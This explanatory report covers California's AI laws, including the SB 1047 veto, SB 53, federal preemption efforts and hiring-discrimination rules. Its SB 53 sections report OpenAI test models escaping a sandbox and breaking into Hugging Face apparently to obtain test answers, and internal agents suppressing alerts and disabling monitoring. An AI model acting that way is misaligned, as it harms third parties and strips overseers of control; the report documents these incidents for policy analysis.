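# California's AI laws: frontier safety, hiring tools, deepfakes and chatbots

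## Who makes California's AI rules, and the federal effort to override them

California has written more law on artificial intelligence than any other US state, and many AI companies have their headquarters there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. The state is home to 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the California Governor's Office (*As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). Congress has passed no general AI law, so a California rule can work as a national one. A company that sells one chatbot across the country has little reason to build a second for Californians.

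California's legislature passes AI statutes, the governor issues executive orders, state agencies write regulations, and the attorney general applies older laws to AI. Since 2025, President Donald Trump's administration and its allies in Congress have been trying to override many of these rules.

### Bills, and a ban that ran out

A bill needs a majority of all the members of each chamber (41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate), so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not done so since 1979, so in practice a veto kills even a bill that passed by a wide margin.

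Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote Assembly Bill 1215 (AB 1215; Senate bills are labeled SB) to keep facial recognition out of police body cameras, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2019. The text in LegiScan's *AB 1215* (2019) barred police from installing, activating or using any biometric surveillance system in connection with an officer's camera. The ban also covered footage the camera had already collected, and officers could not avoid the ban by asking another agency to run the search. Anyone could sue for a court order against a violation, but the bill itself did not provide for damages. The ban did not cover fixed street cameras or mugshot searches.

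Ting had wanted a permanent ban, but he cut it to seven years and then, within about a month, to three, because senators objected to its length (CalMatters, 2019). No California police force was using the technology on body cameras at the time, but police groups objected to losing a future tool. The Riverside Sheriffs' Association said the Coachella music festival and the coming Los Angeles Olympics would need it.

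The ban lapsed on January 1, 2023, and legislators have tried at least three times to replace it. In May 2022, senators voted 19 to 9 for SB 1038, two votes short of the required 21, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022). The next year's attempt, AB 1034, began as a ten-year ban. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cut it to three years, reasoning that the technology might improve quickly, according to the committee's *AB 1034* (2023). The bill passed the Assembly with exactly 41 votes but stalled in the Senate and moved to the inactive file that September, according to LegiScan's *AB 1034* (2023).

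Ting's second attempt, AB 1814 of 2024, was much weaker. It would have let police use facial recognition but barred them from treating a match as the sole ground for an arrest, search or warrant. The Assembly passed it 70 to 0, and the state's police chiefs supported it. Dozens of civil rights groups opposed it because they thought it would legitimize the practice and add little protection. The staff analysis in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814* (2024) supported the second objection, concluding that the Constitution probably already required this limit. The bill died in committee that August, according to CalMatters' *AB 1814*.

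A dispute about accuracy was behind all these votes. The Security Industry Association, a trade group quoted in the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 1814* (2024), cited federal tests in which the top 100 systems matched Black and white men and women with over 99.5% accuracy. Critics answered that such tests use clear photographs. Body cameras shake and have wide lenses that distort faces, and the Assembly committee's staff cited a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100% when the wearer was moving. The federal tests therefore reveal little about accuracy on body cameras, the use that AB 1215 banned. The ban's expiry date also helped its opponents, because once the ban lapsed, supporters needed a new majority to restore it and opponents only had to block that. By 2024, Ting said, state law had "absolutely no parameters" for police use of facial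 recognition. Several cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, kept their own bans.

### Executive orders: the state as a customer

An executive order is an instruction from the governor to state agencies. It binds state employees and affects private companies mainly when they want to sell to the state.

Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT. It concerned generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content. The order, published on the State of California's *Executive order* page, gave agencies 60 days to report on the most useful applications and their risks, and to list every high-risk use already under way. They had until January 2024 to write guidelines for buying and using the technology, and until March to set up closed test environments and analyse threats to the state's energy infrastructure.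 Guidelines on vulnerable communities and training for state workers were due by July.

Most of the visible work came out roughly on time. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* lists a report on benefits and risks in November 2023, buying guidelines in March 2024 (two months late), vendor partnerships in May 2024 and a workforce report in July. In the first trials, the state paid each company $1 and chose tools that handled no personal or confidential data, according to PBS's *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access*.

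Three full contracts followed in April 2025. *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (California Governor's Office, 2025) describes one tool to analyse traffic jams, one to find dangerous stretches of road, and one to help tax call-centre staff search more than 16,000 pages of reference material. The legislature's research division called the timeline "aggressive and premature", according to CapRadio's *Newsom announces new AI agreements for government work* (2025).

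Getting agencies to report on themselves has gone less well. Under a separate state law that covers automated decisions generally, officials said in 2025 that they used no high-risk systems. A year later they reported six, including tools that predict whether prisoners will reoffend and whether unemployment claims are fraudulent, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). That is a reason for caution about any inventory, including the one in Newsom's order, that relies on agencies to judge what counts as high-risk.

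Newsom went further on March 30, 2026 with Executive Order N-5-26, which gave agencies 120 days to recommend ways for AI suppliers to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also directs the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions to label a company a supply-chain risk. According to GovTech's *Newsom Issues New Executive Order on Generative AI*, if the officer finds a label improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order lacks the force of law and relies on the state's purchasing power. A later governor can revoke either order with a signature.

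### Agency regulations

Regulations have the force of law, but an agency can write them only on subjects that a statute authorizes it to regulate. For instance, the California Privacy Protection Agency used powers that voters gave it in 2020 to write rules on automated decisions. The rules took effect in January 2026.

The rulemaking procedure is deliberately slow. The agency publishes its draft with a statement of reasons and takes public comments for at least 45 days. If it then makes substantial changes, it must take comments again. It must answer the objections it receives and finish within a year of the first notice. The Office of Administrative Law, a small state body, then has 30 working days to check, among other things, whether the agency had authority for the rule, showed a need for it and wrote it clearly. The office may not reject a rule because it dislikes the policy. Companies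 that lose in the legislature often get another chance to argue their case during rulemaking, and so do their critics.

### The attorney general and the laws already on the books

Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and the office can act without waiting for a new AI statute. Attorney General Rob Bonta set out that position in two legal advisories in January 2025. In the first, which covered businesses in general, he warned that a company may break consumer protection law if it advertises an AI system as more accurate than it is, or uses one to deceive people with a deepfake (AI-made audio, images or video that falsely appear to show a real person). Civil rights law applies to software that screens tenants or job applicants, just as it would to a human manager. The second advisory covered health care, and one of its examples of a possible violation was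 an insurer using AI to deny claims in a way that overrides doctors' views on necessary treatment.

The advisories created no new duties. They matter in practice largely because of the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its "unlawful" branch, a business that breaks almost any other statute can also face a claim under this one. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up quickly for a product with millions of users. Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can also sue, but they can recover only what they lost.

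Courts may now have to decide how far this kind of law reaches. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The groups' request goes much further than anything in Bonta's advisories.

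Bonta also supervises charities, and this gave him unusual leverage over OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its assets carried a legal obligation to serve its charitable mission. When it set out to restructure so that it could raise money more like an ordinary company, it needed Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. Both let the deal go ahead in October 2025, on conditions:

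- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company.
- On safety and security questions those directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI stays in California and gives Bonta's office notice of significant changes to its governance.

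Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen and a coalition of California nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI, thought Bonta had settled for too little. The foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company, and almost the same people sat on both boards, so directors who were supposed to oversee the company for the charity would be reviewing their own decisions. Some of these groups had wanted the charitable assets moved to an independent body. Bonta's conditions are legal commitments, but they work only if the directors use their powers or his office makes them. He has since shown that he will take OpenAI to court. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit that November over the company's testing of advanced models.

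### Preemption

Federal law can displace, or "preempt", California's AI rules because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. This happens if Congress expressly overrides a state law, if the state law conflicts with a federal one, or if Congress has taken over the whole subject.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband money to fit the Senate's budget rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium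 from the bill. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed later in the year.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. The order also directed the Commerce Department to evaluate state laws and signalled that states with "onerous" ones could lose federal funds, including broadband grants, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

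A president's order, like a governor's, is an instruction to the government's own staff. Trump can tell federal lawyers to sue California, but a California statute stays in force until a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it. The commerce argument is also hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. Threats to funding are limited too, because Congress sets the terms of federal grants and a president cannot freely add new ones. The threats can still put pressure on a state, which may not want to wait years for its money even if it expects to win in court.

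The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal move since that order, takes a stronger position. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its view that neither a president nor an agency can do away with these laws. EPIC is right about presidents, but its claim about agencies is slightly too broad, since a federal regulation can preempt state law when Congress has given the agency power over the subject. Congress has passed no statute that clearly gives an agency that power over AI.

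Supporters of a single national rule argue that complying with fifty sets of requirements costs money and burdens small companies most, that California's legislators should not set policy for people who cannot vote them out, and that delay helps China. Defenders of state action reply that Congress has had years to write a national rule and has not, so preemption now would remove state rules without replacing them. They also argue that states can test an idea and then repair it or let it lapse, as California did with AB 1215.

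The case for a single national rule is fairly strong for model development, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It is much weaker for hiring, health insurance or police cameras, which states regulated long before AI. Some of the federal proposals reflect part of this distinction. In the legislative framework it published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to leave states their powers over child protection, consumer fraud and their own purchases of AI. Newsom's March order on purchasing falls within the last of these, and much of Bonta's work under the Unfair Competition Law would probably survive too.

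The most detailed attempt in Congress to override state AI laws came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. SB 53, California's 2025 safety law for the most powerful models, looks like an obvious target. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

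As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that preempts state AI rules in general, and the 2025 executive order has not repealed any of California's. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The most important question for California is whether that standard would let the state have stricter rules of its own.

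## Frontier AI safety: the SB 1047 veto, SB 53 and the first enforcement

SB 53, the state law that a federal standard would most directly threaten, grew out of a bill that Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would also have covered heavily modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million.

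Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan under SB 1047, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and the attorney general could have sued those that did not.

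Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. The amendments dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat, but he could still ask a court to order a developer to stop. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

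### The public fight

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, supported SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton calling the bill "a very sensible approach." The leading developers had already warned that their models might become dangerous and had promised to test them, so the bill would largely have made those promises enforceable. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and a law that punishes misuse afterwards comes too late if the misuse kills thousands of people.

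Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee every use. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the bill would hurt open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and change. Developers might stop releasing such models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. The shutdown duty covered only the copies that a developer controlled, so it was less of a threat than some critics suggested. The worry about liability was harder to dismiss, because nobody knew how much care a court would consider reasonable when users can strip out a model's safeguards.

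Both sides claimed public support. In a late August poll, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. 70% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its respondents that a new agency would decide how companies could develop AI, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of state bureaucrats. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

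The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the Institute's. The bill would have applied to a startup only if it spent over $100 million training a model or over $10 million modifying one, and the August amendments removed the agency. But the Institute's question mentioned no costs. Neither poll is good evidence of what Californians would have thought after hearing the arguments for and against the bill.

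### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in solving it (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried about curtailing innovation. Wiener replied that the veto message criticized SB 1047 both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description, but it does not address Newsom's point about small models.

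Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model. The bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Wiener did not reply to this directly in his statement. The best available answer is that the bill targeted abilities that are dangerous wherever the model runs, such as helping someone make a weapon.

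Newsom wrote that any rules should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. But their involvement does not show that they had enough evidence. Wiener's argument against waiting was stronger. Without the bill, developers faced only voluntary commitments, which he said "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

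Newsom was also concerned that a fixed framework would fall behind the technology. Wiener answered that the governor's office could have raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. SB 1047 was more flexible than the veto message suggested, since it would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom asked Li to lead a working group on frontier AI with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report that June. The report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

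The group called its approach "trust but verify". Because AI companies know more about their models than any regulator, they would design their own safety practices, but they would have to disclose those practices and the evidence for them so that outsiders could check them. The group recommended independent testing, legal protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who look for flaws, and a system for reporting incidents. It cited tobacco companies as a warning, because they had known more about the harm from smoking than they told the public. It also advised against thresholds based on computing power alone.

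*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a way out of a dilemma, because early rules may lock in policies that do not work and late ones may leave the public exposed. A law that mainly produces evidence should help with later decisions even if legislators have misjudged the risks. Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, co-wrote the report, so this is partly a defence of the approach by someone who helped devise it.

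### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and at first included only the least disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing project called CalCompute. He added safety requirements in July, after the working group issued its report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun training such a model. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes help with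 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write and follow a plan; publish a redacted copy | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" |
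| Shutdown | Ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To Cal OES within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks |
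| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations, generally after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | A group to plan it | A group to plan it, once the legislature provides money |

Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

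The law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. A company must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but it does not have to use any. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes.

Critics also complained that the late amendments had weakened whistleblower protection. The earlier text covered contractors and advisers, but the final one covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger is not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but not for reporting dangerous conduct that is legal. That gap could be large for AI, because few rules govern it.

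CalCompute would give researchers and startups cheap access to computing power they cannot afford to buy. The proposal was part of the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 revived it and calls for a group of academics, labour representatives and others to plan the system and report by January 1, 2027. SB 53 provided no money, and its CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates some.

### Powerful models below the threshold

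Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of what AI could do. SB 53 does not count models below that threshold as frontier models, so Anthropic could release one without the safety report that the law requires for new frontier models, and a serious incident with it might not be reportable. Anthropic has long published safety reports on its models, and does so voluntarily for these.

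This only partly weakens SB 53. The law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and a company that has trained even one model above the computing threshold must still publish a framework and follow it. But the framework only has to address frontier models, so the law may not cover the company's most important product.

Newsom's objection to size-based rules therefore looks stronger than it did in 2024, although he had small, specialized models in mind and these are general-purpose systems from one of the richest developers. He later signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. Its revenue test does not solve the problem, because a developer must also meet the compute test. A law that selected companies by their spending on AI research, and then covered all their most capable models, would avoid much of the problem.

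SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

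OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

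Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it could have clarified the wording before releasing the model. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI instead explained what it meant in the safety report released with the model. A company that writes its own rules has an incentive to write them loosely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

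### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own research, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

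SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these. Even without injury, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit that behaviour, and KQED concluded that OpenAI's test fell within it.

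That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. The bigger obstacle to a duty to report is that breaking out through a technical flaw may not count as deception. In October OpenAI reported the later discovery that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which comes closer to the definition. All of this also assumes that the models had passed 10^26 operations.

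SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The public would not have learned much from a report under SB 53 either, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Ziosi and colleagues, who generally support SB 53, say the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

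### People v. OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large.

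Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How alarming that number is depends on what OpenAI counted, which might range from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to one breaking into another company. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details that would show this.

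The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and to give up any profits from them. SB 53 could still support his unfair-competition claim. He accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

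OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to work with Bonta's office, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The reply does not address whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate in July, which is the core of the case. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, though, because when KQED reported on the attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. If voluntary disclosure leads to a lawsuit, other companies have a reason not to disclose.

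### Proposals to go further

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar safety commitments to the European Union or the federal government, and compared strict state rules to burdening the aerospace industry during the Space Race. A year later, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet higher cybersecurity standards throughout.

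This would address what went wrong in July much better than the current text does. It would also cost money that OpenAI has and smaller rivals may not. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could become a "moat" around established firms (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also thought the protections might be necessary. Legislators could limit the burden on smaller firms by keeping the $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties.

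On September 9, 2026, OpenAI endorsed two bills on outside audits that were awaiting Newsom's decision, Nair reported for the news site Forkast. SB 813 concerns independent assessments of AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Together they would supply much of the checking that SB 53 left out. Standards for auditors matter because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so a lenient one is likely to win more business.

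Bonta and Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, made the most ambitious proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in December 2026. It would cap how much of their computing power the biggest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning using AI to build better AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which would have to file monthly, independently verified safety reports. Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), lawmakers said a package introduced on December 7 included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. The shutdown plans would revive an idea that SB 53 had dropped.

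Kaplan's figures give some support for capping research computing instead of regulating models by the size of their training runs. He argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap would therefore target the algorithmic improvements that let a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations overtake older, larger ones. Deciding what to count would be difficult, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs and almost any experiment there could qualify as AI helping to build AI. A lab that wanted more computing than the cap allowed could relabel its work, and Cal OES would need enough technical staff to notice.

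## Automated decisions: hiring, firing, privacy and health care

SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers. Far more organizations use automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps a person make them. Since 2023, legislators have repeatedly tried and failed to pass one law covering all such systems. Narrower rules on employment, personal data and health care have taken effect instead, and each defines the software differently.

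### Three attempts at a general law

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from San Ramon, wrote AB 331 in 2023, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. All three initially covered "consequential decisions" on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Under their shared basic design, companies would check their software for bias and write up the results in an impact assessment. People would learn that software was being used to help judge them and would have some way to reach a human, which became a right of appeal in AB 1018.

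AB 331 would also have let individuals sue. It stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). AB 2930, which left enforcement to the state, reached the Senate but died there without a final vote after late amendments limited it to employment.

AB 1018 returned to the wider list of decisions. SEIU California, a large service workers' union, and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June 2025, and it cleared two Senate committees. But CalMatters reported that it had more than 70 opponents, and Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) says technology companies helped stop it. Business groups objected to the cost of the assessments and to overlap with rules that two state agencies were writing. Bauer-Kahan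 put the bill off until 2026 to allow more talks with those groups and with Newsom.

Senators revived AB 1018 on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, and weakened it. The legislature's summary of the last version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), no longer mentions impact assessments. Developers would have had to give their customers instructions for using the software. Customers could have met their duty to notify people by posting a general statement on a website. Anyone who then received an unfavorable decision would have been given an explanation within 30 days and a chance to appeal. The Senate still never voted on the bill, and the California Hospital Association, which had opposed it, lists it as dead in its *Bill Tracker*.

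Removing the assessments from AB 1018 mattered more than the other changes. Suppose a large retailer uses software to score résumés, and it passes 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. A woman it rejects could appeal, but she could not know that the software passes women less often, because she sees only her own result. The 2025 version of the bill would have required the developer to look for such a gap, while the final version would have left her with only the appeal.

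### Civil rights: unequal results without intent

The retailer must already follow regulations from the California Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination law. The regulations took effect on October 1, 2025 and apply to employers with at least five employees. They define an automated decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as a job or promotion, or helps a person make one. The résumé scorer therefore counts even if a recruiter makes every final choice. The definition excludes spreadsheets unless someone uses them to make such decisions.

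The regulations confirm that an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which means that a rule has an unequal effect on a protected group, even without proof of intent to discriminate. For example, an applicant challenging a scoring tool must first show that it puts women at a disadvantage. The employer can then defend the tool by proving that it serves a business need and measures something the job requires. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would work as well and exclude fewer women.

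The retailer's scorer passes women at 0.6 times the rate it passes men. Under federal guidelines from 1978, which California adopted for its own law, a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence of disparate impact. The scorer would have needed to pass 48 women to reach 0.8. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand times if the scorer were equally likely to pass men and women.

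The ratio alone does not settle the case. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women had passed, the ratio would also be under 0.8, but chance could easily explain it. Even with 200 applicants, the retailer might have a defence. A scorer that favours people with forklift licences may be lawful if the warehouse job involves driving a forklift. A scorer that marks people down for gaps in employment would be harder to defend, because total experience might predict performance just as well and exclude fewer mothers. The retailer could still be liable even if it hired equal numbers of men and women from those who passed. The US Supreme Court held in 1982, under federal law, that a fair final result does not excuse a discriminatory earlier test.

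The regulations make bias testing, or its absence, relevant evidence if someone brings a claim, but they do not require the retailer to test. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what the results were and what the employer did about them. A retailer that found the 0.6 ratio and changed the scorer would be in a much better position than one that never tested, while one that found it and kept using the scorer unchanged might be in the worst position. The regulations give employers a weaker incentive to test than a legal duty would, since an employer may reasonably expect that no applicant will bring a claim.

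Employers must also keep the records, including data from the automated system, for four years, up from two. Nobody could calculate the ratio without the scores of people who were turned down.

The same rules apply when the retailer later dismisses a worker on software's advice, because the software facilitated the decision. The worker would need evidence from more than one dismissal to show that the software recommends dismissing, say, older employees unusually often. State law has mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, leaving states and private plaintiffs to bring most of them.

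### Privacy: notice, opting out and access

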